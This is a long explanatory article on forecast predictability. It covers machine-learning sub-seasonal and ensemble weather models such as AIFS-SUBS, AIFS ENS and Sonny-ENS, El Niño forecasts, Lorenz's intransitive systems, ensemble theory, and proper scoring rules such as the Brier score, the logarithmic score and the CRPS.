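The logistic map also illustrates a prediction of the second kind. If the multiplier changes from 4 to 2, every starting value between 0 and 1 leads to 0.5, and the share of values below 1/4 falls from one third to zero. We can predict this without knowing the current value, because the change alters the distribution.

The seasons are the most reliable example in weather, since astronomers can predict the Earth's tilt and orbit far ahead. Future carbon dioxide concentrations are harder to predict because they depend on what people do. Lorenz cautioned that an outside influence helps a forecaster only as far ahead as the influence itself can be predicted. A non-periodic influence, such as changing solar activity, will eventually become unpredictable.

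Barnston and colleagues attribute part of the skill of IRI's temperature forecasts to the warming trend, an effect of outside forcing that made seasons above the old normal more likely. The forecasts still gave such seasons too little probability. Barnston and colleagues suggested improving the models by including the rise in greenhouse gases, which the models left out.

### Weeks 2 to 6

Forecasting is especially difficult in the *sub-seasonal* range, from the second to the sixth week. The atmosphere's initial state has lost most of its influence by then, while the signal from the ocean and land is still weak compared with ordinary weather. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores weekly averages instead of single days. Much of the skill comes from a few large patterns that are present only some of the time.

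The *Madden–Julian Oscillation* is a region of heavy cloud and rain that moves slowly eastwards along the equator from the Indian Ocean over a month or two. In 2013, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble could predict it skilfully about 27 days ahead, after gaining roughly a day of lead time per year since 2004. The North Atlantic Oscillation, a see-saw in air pressure that affects European winters, is also a large pattern but changes faster, and the ensemble could predict it skilfully only 13 days ahead.

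AIFS-SUBS is ECMWF's first machine-learning model built for this range. ECMWF announced on 4 December 2026 that it had started running the model experimentally in real time. The model forecasts in 24-hour steps, compared with 6-hour steps in ECMWF's medium-range version, so errors have fewer steps in which to accumulate. It also covers more of the stratosphere and tracks the heat radiated to space, which shows where tropical storm clouds are.

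Schloer and colleagues tested AIFS-SUBS on 2007–2011, which they had kept out of its training. They counted a forecast of the Madden–Julian Oscillation as skilful while its correlation with observations exceeded 0.5. For the cloud component, AIFS-SUBS was skilful for 33 days and the physics-based model for 25. For an index that combines cloud and wind, the two models' probability scores did not differ significantly after day 12. Five years contain few independent episodes of the oscillation, so Schloer and colleagues want longer real-time tests before treating the eight-day gain as firm.

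Another pattern, the *sudden stratospheric warming*, gives forecasters early notice of changes near the ground. In winter, strong westerly winds circle the Arctic at a height of about 30 km. Occasionally they collapse and reverse within days. In the following weeks, cold, dry weather becomes more likely in northern Europe, and warm, wet weather becomes more likely in the south.

In forecasts started on 13 January for the January 2009 warming, half of the AIFS-SUBS ensemble predicted that the winds would reverse, while no member of the physics-based ensemble did. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), 45 members of the AIFS-SUBS ensemble predicted the warming of 10 November 2026 seventeen days ahead. These are two individual successes, and ensembles can also predict warmings that never happen.

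A better comparison uses all the warmings in the models' own runs for the winters of 2007–2011. AIFS-SUBS produced 112 and the physics-based model 98. In both models, only about half had a strong effect at the surface, so a forecaster who knew a warming was coming would still be unsure about the weather there.

Forecasts four weeks ahead are typically vague. On 29 November 2026, for example, AIFS-SUBS predicted that Christmas week would be about 1 °C warmer than normal over most of Europe. ECMWF describes such a forecast as a shift in likelihood relative to climatology, not a precise forecast.

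### The AI Weather Quest

Tests on past weather can overstate a model's skill, since its developers may tune it until it does well on known cases. ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a competition that began in August 2025, avoids this by collecting forecasts before the outcome is known. Each week, teams give probabilities for five categories of weekly temperature, air pressure and precipitation, from the lowest fifth of the climatological range to the highest. The forecasts cover days 19–25 and days 26–32. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of climatology scores 0.

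*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a forecasting competition that more than 45 teams entered in its first year. With scores averaged across the three variables, five models beat climatology at both lead times from September to November 2025, and seven did so from December to February. MicroDuet, which uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, came first at both lead times in both seasons. It was also significantly better than the physics-based forecasts for every variable at both lead times. The best models trained only on past data had few significant advantages, except for precipitation.

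A version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5 took part. From mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026, its average score was slightly better than the physics-based model's, but Schloer and colleagues describe the two as comparable. The physics-based model was better for temperature, and AIFS-SUBS was significantly better for precipitation in week three.

All the scores are low. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, the MicroDuet paper, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) report that over 2016–2024 ECMWF's physics-based forecasts scored 0.07–0.10 for temperature in weeks three and four, and close to zero for precipitation. A score of 0.10 means the squared error of the probabilities was 10% lower than climatology's. The forecasts reached these scores only after a routine ECMWF correction, which compares each forecast with the model's own past forecasts to remove its systematic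 errors. Without this correction, the temperature forecasts were worse than climatology.

The method of Guan and colleagues learns further corrections from past forecasts and recent weather, which raised the temperature scores by another 26–37%. In autumn 2025, the corrected precipitation forecasts of all six weather agencies in the comparison scored below climatology, while MicroDuet scored 0.06–0.07. Some of the loss of skill beyond two weeks therefore comes from correctable faults in the models rather than from the intrinsic limit on detail.

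Skill in the first year also depended heavily on circumstances. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* does not name MicroDuet's team among the top scorers for March to May 2026. More models beat climatology as the year went on, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the rise to new entrants. The number of skilful models among regular participants changed little. Skill was particularly high during the developing El Niño and recent heatwaves, so a year without a strong El Niño may produce lower scores.

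### El Niño, months ahead

El Niño can be predicted further ahead than the weather because it involves heat stored in the upper ocean, which moves and disperses over months. Forecasters usually track it by how far the average sea temperature in Niño 3.4, a central stretch of the equatorial Pacific, is from normal. By the traditional definition, El Niño is present when the three-month average stays at least 0.5 °C above normal for at least five months in a row.

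Recent machine-learning models have produced forecasts that correlate above 0.5 with this index at very long lead times. *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) reports lead times of 16 to 20 months, depending on the test.

 

*Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) reports skillful forecasts up to 26 months ahead for 1980–2021, although skill was lower after 2000. These results come from forecasts of past events, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained.

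Forecasts made early in the year are less reliable. Between March and May the tropical Pacific is often in transition, and small disturbances can determine whether warming develops or fades. This *spring predictability barrier* usually limits reliable warning to about six months, according to *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026* (2026). In spring, forecasts on which more than 75% of ensemble members agree are often false alarms.

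The start of an event is also harder to predict than its continuation. Beyond the first three forecast seasons, physics-based models correctly predicted the onset of La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, less than 20% of the time. This figure comes from NOAA data reposted by the water-news blog Coyote Gulch in *How good have models been at predicting #ENSO in the 21st century* (2025).

Forecasts of the 2026 El Niño changed as the lead time shortened. In January, NOAA's Climate Prediction Center gave a 61% chance of El Niño for August–October. A month later, *Climate network and complexity based ENSO forecast for 2026* concluded that an El Niño would probably not start that year. Space Daily's *Forecasters say a strong El Niño is building again in the Pacific* (2026) reported that by mid-May the Center's odds were 82% for El Niño by the middle of the year and 96% for the following winter.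 NOAA declared in June that El Niño had begun. The February forecast favored the wrong outcome, but one miss is weak evidence about the reliability of a method that gives probabilities.

Forecasters were less certain how strong the event would become than whether it would continue. In October, WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) reported high confidence that El Niño would strengthen further, based on the narrow spread among forecast systems. On 8 October, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave an 83% chance that the October–December average would exceed every event since 1950. By 12 November, the center had lowered this to about 60%, even though El Niño had strengthened since the earlier forecast. It also warned that the usual regional effects were more likely than normal but not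 guaranteed.

### When coarse forecasts fail

The laws of some systems allow more than one set of long-run statistics. Lorenz called these systems *intransitive*, and those with only one possible set *transitive*. In an intransitive system, the starting state determines which set applies.

A small change to the logistic map can make even its long-run average unpredictable. In the changed map, x runs from −1 to 1, and each step applies the usual rule to the size of x and keeps its sign. The long-run average is +0.5 for runs that start above zero and −0.5 for runs that start below it. If the starting value is so close to zero that a forecaster can't measure its sign, the average is as uncertain as a coin toss, and averaging over a longer period doesn't help.

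Lorenz was especially interested in *almost intransitive* systems, which stay in one regime for a long time but eventually leave it. The system becomes almost intransitive if the sign of x flips whenever its size exceeds 0.999999, which happens about once in 1,600 steps. There is a 94% chance that the sign won't flip in the next 100 steps, so a forecaster who knows the present sign can predict the average of x over those steps well. Over a million steps the average is close to zero, so a researcher who used a 100-step run to estimate the system's climate would be badly wrong.

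Lorenz concluded from this that the more predictable the climate is in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If a simulated century stays in one regime, it is predictable but doesn't represent the full range of the climate. To find how carbon dioxide changes the long-run statistics, a modeller has to run the simulation for longer than a regime lasts. Lorenz mentioned a conjecture that ice ages and the warm periods between them are two regimes of an almost intransitive system. He did not know whether the real system of atmosphere, ocean and land was transitive.

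Coarse forecasts also fail when the outcome depends on one small event. Averaging works because many independent variations partly cancel, and they can't cancel if one of them outweighs all the rest. Forecasters can predict the number of tropical storms in an ocean basin with some skill months ahead, because the total depends on many storms. But the total damage to one city in a season, though also a coarse quantity, may depend almost entirely on whether a single hurricane turns north a day early, and it is then no more predictable than that turn.

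*Tracing Uncertainties of Extreme El Niño Prediction to Mesoscale Ocean Currents* (2026) links the uncertainty in forecasts of extreme El Niño events to currents far smaller than the Pacific-wide warming. But its machine-learning ocean model forecast El Niño skilfully more than eight months ahead, whichever month the forecast started in. These small currents may therefore affect how strong an event becomes more than whether it occurs.

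### A test for confident coarse forecasts

A forecaster can be confident of a coarse outcome if nearly all trajectories consistent with present knowledge lead to it, however much they differ otherwise. The probability of an outcome is the share of possible present states that lead to it, with each state weighted by its plausibility.

In the logistic map, we can forecast that about a third of the values will fall below 1/4 in the long run, because nearly every starting value leads to that share. We can't reliably forecast that the value at step 60 will be below 1/4, because only a third of the possible starting values lead there. Lorenz gave a real example when he wrote that we could "almost surely" make an excellent forecast a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age would not yet have begun, though he allowed a bare possibility that it would be wrong. The same reasoning supports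 WMO's forecast of El Niño for January–March 2027, but not the forecast of a mild European Christmas.

The test accounts for what forecasters don't know about the system's laws and outside influences, so it covers more than the trajectories that one model produces. If every available model has the same fault, all their runs can produce an outcome that doesn't occur in the real system. False alarms in spring El Niño forecasts show that agreement among ensemble members can be misleading.

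## How ensembles turn one forecast into probabilities

The probability of frost next Tuesday can be defined as the share of plausible present states of the atmosphere that lead to frost. Nobody can follow every one of those states forward to calculate it exactly, so forecasting centres follow a few dozen and count how many end in frost.

### The Liouville equation

Let ρ(X, t) be the probability density of the state X at time t, which is high where the true state is likely to be. With the laws of motion written as before, dXᵢ/dt = Fᵢ, the density obeys the *Liouville equation*:

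∂ρ/∂t = −Σᵢ ∂(Fᵢρ)/∂Xᵢ

Probability behaves here like the mass of a fluid, so the amount in a small region of states changes only when trajectories carry some in or out. The equation has no random terms, so all the uncertainty comes from the starting density.

If errors in a single variable double every two days, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C becomes twice as wide and half as tall after two days, and four times as wide and a quarter as tall after four. With more variables, the probability density stretches in some directions and shrinks in others. *Predicting uncertainty in forecasts of weather and climate* (Palmer, 1999) describes how a ball of possible states becomes an ellipsoid during the first day or two, then bends and folds. It eventually spreads into the invariant distribution, which is climatology, and the forecast then has no skill.

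A density over ten million variables is far too large to store. Even ten values per variable would need a table with 10 to the power of ten million entries. The equation has a formal solution that avoids the table, but Palmer explains that it doesn't help in practice. To find the chance of rain in London in two days, a forecaster would have to trace every rainy state back to the present, and small errors ruin such backward calculations. The forecaster would also need millions of stretching factors for each state, as well as the starting density, which nobody knows well.

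### Epstein's moments and Leith's samples

In 1969 Edward Epstein proposed forecasting only the mean of each variable and the variances and covariances, instead of the full probability density. But the equations of motion contain products of variables, and the average of X² is the square of the mean plus the variance. The forecast of the mean therefore depends on the variances, which depend on third-order quantities, and so on without end. Epstein had to leave out the quantities above some order, which causes substantial errors once the density starts to bend. A model with ten million variables also has about 50 trillion covariances. *Short-Range Ensemble Forecasting of Quantitative Precipitation* (Du, Mullen and Sanders, 1997) calls the method impractical except for very small models.

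Cecil Leith's 1974 alternative was to draw a limited number of starting states at random, run the ordinary model from each, and treat the results as a random sample of the forecast density. If the true probability of an event is p and the ensemble has M members, the fraction of members with the event typically misses p by

√( p(1 − p)/M )

For p = 30%, the standard error is 14 percentage points with 10 members, 6 with 50 and 1.4 with 1,000. The formula doesn't include the number of variables in the model, which is why fifty runs can give a usable probability of frost in one town. But fifty runs can't map the whole probability density. Palmer cites a three-variable system for which even a hundred or so points can be too few. Fifty members are also too few for rare events, since an event with a 1% chance occurs in an average of only 0.5 members per ensemble.

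### Building an operational ensemble

The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) began running an ensemble operationally in 1992, and ECMWF followed soon after. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, has 50 perturbed members and a *control*, which is an unperturbed forecast started from the best estimate of the present state.

The estimate of the atmosphere's current state combines observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. Suppose the earlier forecast puts the temperature at 10 °C and a thermometer reads 12 °C, each with a typical error of 1 °C. If the errors are independent, the best estimate is 11 °C, with a typical error of 0.7 °C. The perturbations added to this estimate to create the ensemble should be about as large as the remaining error. ECMWF obtains some of them by repeating the whole estimation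 with slightly altered inputs.

The centre also adds perturbations called *singular vectors*, the patterns of error that grow fastest over the first days of the forecast. Fifty random perturbations would mostly miss these patterns among the millions of possible ones, and the members would stay too close together. Because the centre chooses some perturbations deliberately, the members aren't strictly random draws, and the sampling formula is only approximate.

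Forecasters also have to allow for faults in the model. The model's grid is too coarse to show individual clouds, so the model estimates their combined effect with a formula. In the scheme Palmer describes, ECMWF multiplied the results of such formulas by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5, keeping the same number over several neighbouring grid points and time steps. These random numbers can change a forecast considerably, as four two-day forecasts from identical starting states show. Two potential tropical cyclones lay near Australia and in the west Pacific. Only the western one became intense in one run, only the eastern one in another, both in a third and neither in the fourth.

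The raw probability of an event is the fraction of ensemble members in which it occurs. If 15 of 50 members have a temperature below zero, the raw probability of frost is 30%.

Raw counts need correcting because the model may be too warm at a given place or its members too close together. A common method for temperature fits a bell curve, using past forecasts to calculate its centre and width from the ensemble's mean and spread. Suppose tonight's ensemble averages 2 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. About one member in 50 will be below zero, so the raw chance of frost is 2%. If similar forecasts have been 0.5 °C too warm on average, with errors one and a half times as large as the spread implied, the corrected curve has a mean of 1.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, which gives a 16% chance of frost.

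Centres can also combine their ensembles, since each ensemble has different faults. TIGGE, an archive that started receiving data in October 2006, holds operational ensemble forecasts from 13 global centres. Researchers use it to find where the ensembles disagree and to test whether a combination predicts better than any single ensemble (Lock, Fuentes and colleagues, *TIGGE at 20*, 2026).

### Why the ensemble mean has the lowest error

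Averaging the members gives a point forecast, the ensemble mean, which usually has a smaller error than a single run. The reason is clearest at very long lead times. Let o be the observed anomaly at some place and f the anomaly in one member, both with mean zero and variance σ². When no skill remains, f and o are unrelated, so their product averages zero and

average of (f − o)² = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

The mean of M unrelated members has variance σ²/M, so its mean-square error is

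σ²/M + σ² = (1 + 1/M)σ²

Climatology always forecasts an anomaly of zero, so its error is just the variance of the weather, σ².

| Forecast with no skill left | Mean-square error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| One realistic forecast | 2σ² | 1.41σ |
| Mean of 2 members | 1.5σ² | 1.22σ |
| Mean of 10 members | 1.1σ² | 1.05σ |
| Mean of 50 members | 1.02σ² | 1.01σ |
| Climatology | σ² | σ |

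This is why a single forecast's error eventually exceeds climatology's by 41%. The same calculation works at shorter lead times if the real weather behaves like another member of the ensemble. In that case, σ² is the variance of the members around their mean, which is smaller than the climatological variance while the forecast still has skill.

A single forecast that misplaces a storm has large errors in two places, where it put the storm and where the storm really was. If the 50 members of an ensemble each put the storm in a different place, their mean has a shallow dip in pressure over the whole area, which is inaccurate but avoids the largest errors. The mean map may therefore show no deep storm even though every member contains one. When no skill is left, the anomalies of a 50-member mean are only 14% as large as real ones.

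Du and colleagues found both effects in 25 forecasts of a violent storm that crossed the central United States in December 1987. Six-hour rainfall totals at a single point differed by as much as three inches between members. Averaging reduced the root-mean-square error, and eight to ten members gave nearly 90% of the improvement. The formula gives a similar figure for ten members, 90% of the possible reduction in squared error. But smoothing could worsen the scores for the area and location of rain. Averaging fifty forecasts of downpours in different places produces widespread light rain, so the number of members with heavy rain is a better guide to the risk of flooding.

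The mean is also a poor summary when the members split into two groups, for example when one group has a storm passing north of a city and the other has it passing south. The mean track then runs over the city, where few members forecast the storm.

### Spread as a forecast of error

The *spread* of an ensemble of M members is the standard deviation of the members around their mean. If the real weather behaves like one more member, the average squared error of the mean equals the average squared spread times (1 + 1/M). Forecasters check this with the *spread–skill ratio*, which is the spread, corrected for ensemble size, divided by the root-mean-square error of the mean. The ideal ratio is 1, and a lower ratio means that the members are too close together and the ensemble is overconfident.

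An ensemble with the same spread every day could pass this test without giving warning of unusually uncertain days. Forecasters therefore also group forecasts with similar spread and check whether the groups with more spread have larger errors. *A comparison of predictors of the error of weather forecasts* (Roulston, 2005) did this with ECMWF's forecasts for North America in 2004. For each point on the map, the predictors of the control forecast's error were the ensemble's spread, the average error over the previous 30 days, and how steeply the forecast field changed nearby.

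| Predictor of error (500-millibar height, four days ahead) | Correlation with actual error | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | 0.43 | 18% |
| Average error of recent forecasts | 0.27 | 7% |
| Local gradient | 0.25 | 6% |

The correlation of 0.43 is low partly because the spread predicts only the range of likely errors, so a very uncertain forecast can still turn out right by luck. Even under highly idealised conditions, the correlation is unlikely to exceed about 0.8. When Roulston averaged the errors over groups of 1,000 forecasts with similar spread, luck mostly cancelled out, and the average error rose almost linearly with the spread.

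Recent forecast errors take almost no computation to calculate, and they added useful information for temperature near the ground. Roulston therefore suggested using them to supplement an ensemble, or as a substitute where no ensemble exists.

### Machine-learning ensembles

Machine-learning models trained to minimise squared error produce smooth maps because the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) note in *AIFS-CRPS* that ensembles built from such models tend to have too little spread. Newer models are trained to produce a whole distribution of outcomes.

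GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, is a *diffusion model*. In training, it learns to remove random noise added to weather maps, using the preceding weather as a guide. To make a forecast, it starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Different starting noise produces a different ensemble member. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) reports that GenCast scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable and lead time.

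ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS puts fresh random noise into the network at every six-hour step. During training it makes a small set of forecasts from the same starting state, and its developers score them together with a version of the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole distribution. With two members x₁ and x₂ and the true value y, the "fair" version of the score is

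½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Lower scores are better. If the true temperature is 10 °C, two members at 12 °C score 2, members at 11 and 13 °C score 1, and members at 9 and 13 °C score 0. The last term lowers the score when the members differ. Scattering them as widely as possible still doesn't give the best score, because the model draws each member independently and widely scattered pairs often land on the same side of the truth, which raises the score a great deal.

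However, if one member is exactly right, the fair score does not penalize the other, whatever its value. Lang and colleagues therefore mixed in 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which gives less credit for disagreement between members.

From February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS was 5–20% better than the physics-based ensemble for most variables above the surface, but often worse at heights above about 16 km. Its spread for the 500-millibar height was too large outside the tropics, probably because it started from perturbations designed for the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors.

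ECMWF made the model operational on 1 July 2025 as AIFS ENS. It reports improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble. Against weather-station measurements, temperature forecasts were better at all lead times, but rainfall forecasts were better only in the first half of the range, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. The model's grid is also coarser, with a spacing of 31 km compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble.

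A second version followed on 12 May 2026, together with an upgrade of the physics-based system that supplies AIFS ENS with its starting states (analyses). The upgrade made the starting states more accurate, yet AIFS forecasts from them got significantly worse. ECMWF recovered the skill only by retraining the model on the new analyses (ECMWF, 2026). Work on removing this dependence is under way, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that forecasts directly from observations and now runs in real time.

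In November 2026, Cheon showed that one graphics processor is enough to train and run a skilful ensemble. Cheon's model, Sonny-ENS, combines three small networks and creates its members by randomly switching off parts of them at each step. Training took 2.7 days, and the processor can then produce 51 members for 15 days ahead in 69 seconds. In tests on 2022, Sonny-ENS had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of variable and lead time, and was 8.3% better on average for the main variables over days 1–10. It was 2.2% better than the operational GenCast. FGN, a later Google DeepMind model, had a CRPS 6.3% lower than that of Sonny-ENS.

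Part of Sonny-ENS's short-range advantage comes from how it was tested. It started from ERA5, the same dataset used to measure accuracy, while the models it was compared with started from operational analyses. When Sonny-ENS was started from an operational analysis instead, its CRPS rose by 9–14% on day 1 but by less than 1.5% after day 10.

The spread of Sonny-ENS is nevertheless realistic, with an average spread–skill ratio of 0.99. Over three days, the spread in the 500-millibar height grew 4.2-fold near 50°N but only 1.5-fold at the equator. This pattern closely followed the map of baroclinic instability, although nothing in the training specified it. The model has therefore learned where errors of ordinary size grow, which is different from capturing the fast growth of tiny errors that other machine-learning models miss.

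Its forecast for 19 July 2022, when temperatures in England first exceeded 40 °C, shows why an ensemble's range is useful as well as its mean. Five days ahead, the mean forecast for England and northern France was 7.7 °C above normal, and individual members ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 °C above normal. The observed anomaly was 9.35 °C, above the mean but within the range.

Global scores are a poor guide to which ensemble is best for a particular town. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* compares AIFS-CRPS with the Met Office's regional physics-based ensemble in forecasting UK temperatures.

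In that 2026 comparison, the regional ensemble was better at every lead time except day five. A blend weighted toward the more skilful forecast was better than either.

A forecast can also combine physics-based and machine-learning models. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) describes an ensemble in which machine-learning forecasts steer the large-scale flow of ECMWF's physics-based members. This hybrid predicted wind near the ground better than either of the systems it combines, but AIFS ENS remained substantially better for temperature. None of these methods prevents the loss of skill with lead time. In *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026), AIFS ENS was the most skilful of a group of machine-learning ensembles at every lead time, but by day 15 the skill of all of them had fallen towards that of climatology.

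### The argument that ensembles lose 18 hours

Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble forecasting*, argue that the whole ensemble approach is a mistake because the control forecast starts from the best available estimate of the atmosphere, and perturbing that estimate almost always makes it worse.

Their argument is geometric. With a single variable, a random shift has an even chance of moving the forecast towards the truth. But they estimate that errors in the 500-millibar height over the northern mid-latitudes can vary in about 33 independent ways. A random shift in 33 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the actual error. By Pythagoras's theorem, a shift as large as the error then doubles the squared distance from the truth. In NCEP's 20-member ensemble for the winter of 2017–18, even the best member was on average worse than the control until day 3.5.

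Feng and colleagues measured the damage by splitting each forecast anomaly into a part that matches the pattern of the observed anomaly and a part unrelated to it. They define Information as the squared size of the matching part relative to the observed anomaly, and Noise as the squared size of the unrelated part. Both the members and their mean had as much Information as a control forecast issued about 18 hours earlier. Feng and colleagues equate this loss with eight years of progress in forecasting. The mean still had a smaller error than the control, because averaging removed more Noise than Information.

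They conclude that any rational user would do better with the control forecast and a statistical estimate of its uncertainty from past errors, at a fraction of the cost. They also doubt the value of ensemble spread, which they say explains only about 10% of the daily variation in error.

### The case for ensembles

The finding about individual members is sound, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong. When a forecast has many variables, any random sample from the correct distribution lies further from the truth than the distribution's centre. A user who wants the chance of frost in one town needs the right spread in only one variable, and Feng and colleagues accept that the range of an ensemble usually includes the outcome for a single variable.

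The 18-hour figure also depends on the definition of Information, because multiplying a forecast's anomalies by a constant greater than 1 increases its Information. Suppose the control's anomalies are as large as real ones and have a matching part of 0.6, so its Information is 0.36 and its Noise is 0.64. Suppose the ensemble mean has a matching part of 0.55 and Noise of 0.36. Its Information is only 0.30, so it appears worse than the control. But its anomalies are smaller than real ones, and enlarging them to normal size raises its Information to 0.46, above the control's 0.36.

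Anomaly correlation avoids this problem because rescaling doesn't change it. In the example, it is 0.60 for the control and 0.68 for the mean. The mean also scores higher in real forecasts. Based on Cheon's scores for 2020, the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had an anomaly correlation about 0.06 higher than that of the centre's single high-resolution forecast, averaged over the main variables and days 1–10.

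The most direct test of an ensemble is to apply the same statistical correction to it and to a single forecast, then compare the resulting probabilities. Roulston and Smith did this in 2003, and the ensemble's probabilities scored much better from day 3 to day 10, even though the single forecast came from a higher-resolution model. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to reduced noise rather than to daily changes in spread. They may be largely right, but the ensemble still gave users better probabilities.

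Daily changes in spread do affect the CRPS, contrary to the claim that they have no effect. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C on half of all days and 3 °C on the other half. A forecaster who knows which kind of day it is gets an average CRPS of 1.13 °C. One who uses the same spread every day can do no better than 1.20 °C. Knowing the kind of day improves the score by 6% even with this large contrast between days, so average scores understate how useful it is to know which days are risky.

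The objection that ensembles take too much computing was stronger when every member needed a full run of a physics-based model. It hardly applies to an ensemble that takes about a minute on one processor. For a single detailed map of the next day or two, though, the control forecast is still a better choice than a randomly chosen perturbed member.

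## How probability forecasts are scored, and how confidence should fall with lead time

If an ensemble gives a 30% chance of frost, the forecast isn't wrong whether or not frost occurs. A single night can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, consider it difficult, if not impossible, to evaluate a single probability forecast usefully.

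One outcome still provides a little evidence. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 60%, a frost is twice as likely under the second forecast, so if a frost occurs, it doubles the odds that the second forecaster is the better informed. This evidence adds up over many nights. If 100 independent forecasts of 30% are correct, we should expect about 30 frosts, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Fifty frosts would be strong evidence that the stated probability was too low. But nights in the same cold spell aren't independent, and neither are neighbouring towns, so 100 such forecasts may contain much less evidence than 100 independent ones.

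### The Brier score

For a yes-or-no event, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the average over all forecasts of the penalty

(p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. A 30% forecast of frost scores 0.49 if frost occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared errors for every category, including "no rain", which gives a yes-or-no event twice the score it has on the modern scale. His example had ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On the modern scale the forecasts scored 0.095 and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, which gives a skill score of 0.55 relative to the constant forecast.

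Brier's aim was to stop forecasters from "playing the system", which means forecasting something other than what they believe in order to get a better score. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The penalty the forecaster expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and the squared term is zero only if p = q. Stating the true belief therefore minimises the expected penalty, and stating any other probability adds (p − q)² to it. A score is *proper* if no other stated probability has a better expected score than the true belief, and *strictly proper* if none does as well.

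Some natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y, a forecaster who believed that rain had a 60% chance would expect a penalty of 0.48 for forecasting 60% but only 0.40 for forecasting 100%, and so would have an incentive to exaggerate.

The proof doesn't require the event to have a "true" probability. Bröcker and Smith point out that an improper score is internally inconsistent, because it can rank another forecast above q even when q describes exactly how the outcomes arise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) add in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper even when they are based on a proper score. For skill scores based on the Brier score, Murphy showed in 1973 that the amount a forecaster can gain by exploiting this impropriety becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts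 grows.

### The logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score

The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−log₂(probability given to the outcome)

With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 0 if the forecaster gave the outcome that occurred a probability of 100%, 1 bit if 50%, and 2 bits if 25%. The expected penalty, −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p), is again smallest at p = q. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this score in 1952 and, according to Bröcker and Smith, suggested that the Met Office's funding should vary with it.

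For a quantity such as temperature, the logarithmic score depends only on the height of the forecast's probability curve at the observed value, so near misses earn no credit. If the temperature turns out to be 10 °C, a curve with most of its probability near 11 °C scores the same as one with most of it near 20 °C, as long as both have the same height at 10 °C.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which the previous section introduced for ensembles, does take distance into account. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower. Each threshold x defines a yes-or-no event with its own Brier penalty, and the CRPS adds these penalties over all thresholds:

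CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x)]² dx

where H(x) is 1 if the observed temperature is x or lower, and 0 otherwise. The result is in degrees. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the size of the error, so it can compare point and probability forecasts directly.

If the temperature turns out to be 12 °C, a bell curve centred on 10 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C scores 1.2 °C, while a point forecast of 10 °C scores 2 °C. If the temperature is exactly 10 °C, the curve scores 0.47 °C and the point forecast scores 0. The probability forecast therefore does slightly worse when the point forecast is accurate, but better by a larger margin when the point forecast is far off.

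Propriety also matters when developers use a score to train a model. Bröcker and Smith show that the average squared distance between the forecast distribution and the outcome is improper, because it counts any spread as extra error. A model trained to minimise it would learn to produce ensembles with no spread. The CRPS does not have this fault. ECMWF reports that NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's FGN use the CRPS-based training that it developed for AIFS-CRPS.

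### Penalties for wrong forecasts made with near certainty

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

When an event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 1,000, while the logarithmic score gives the second an extra penalty of 3.3 bits. A single forecast of 0% for something that then happens makes a forecaster's average logarithmic score infinitely bad, however good the other forecasts are. The logarithmic score is therefore unsuitable for raw ensemble counts, which give a probability of zero to an event that occurs in none of 50 members, but using probabilities from a fitted curve avoids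 this problem.

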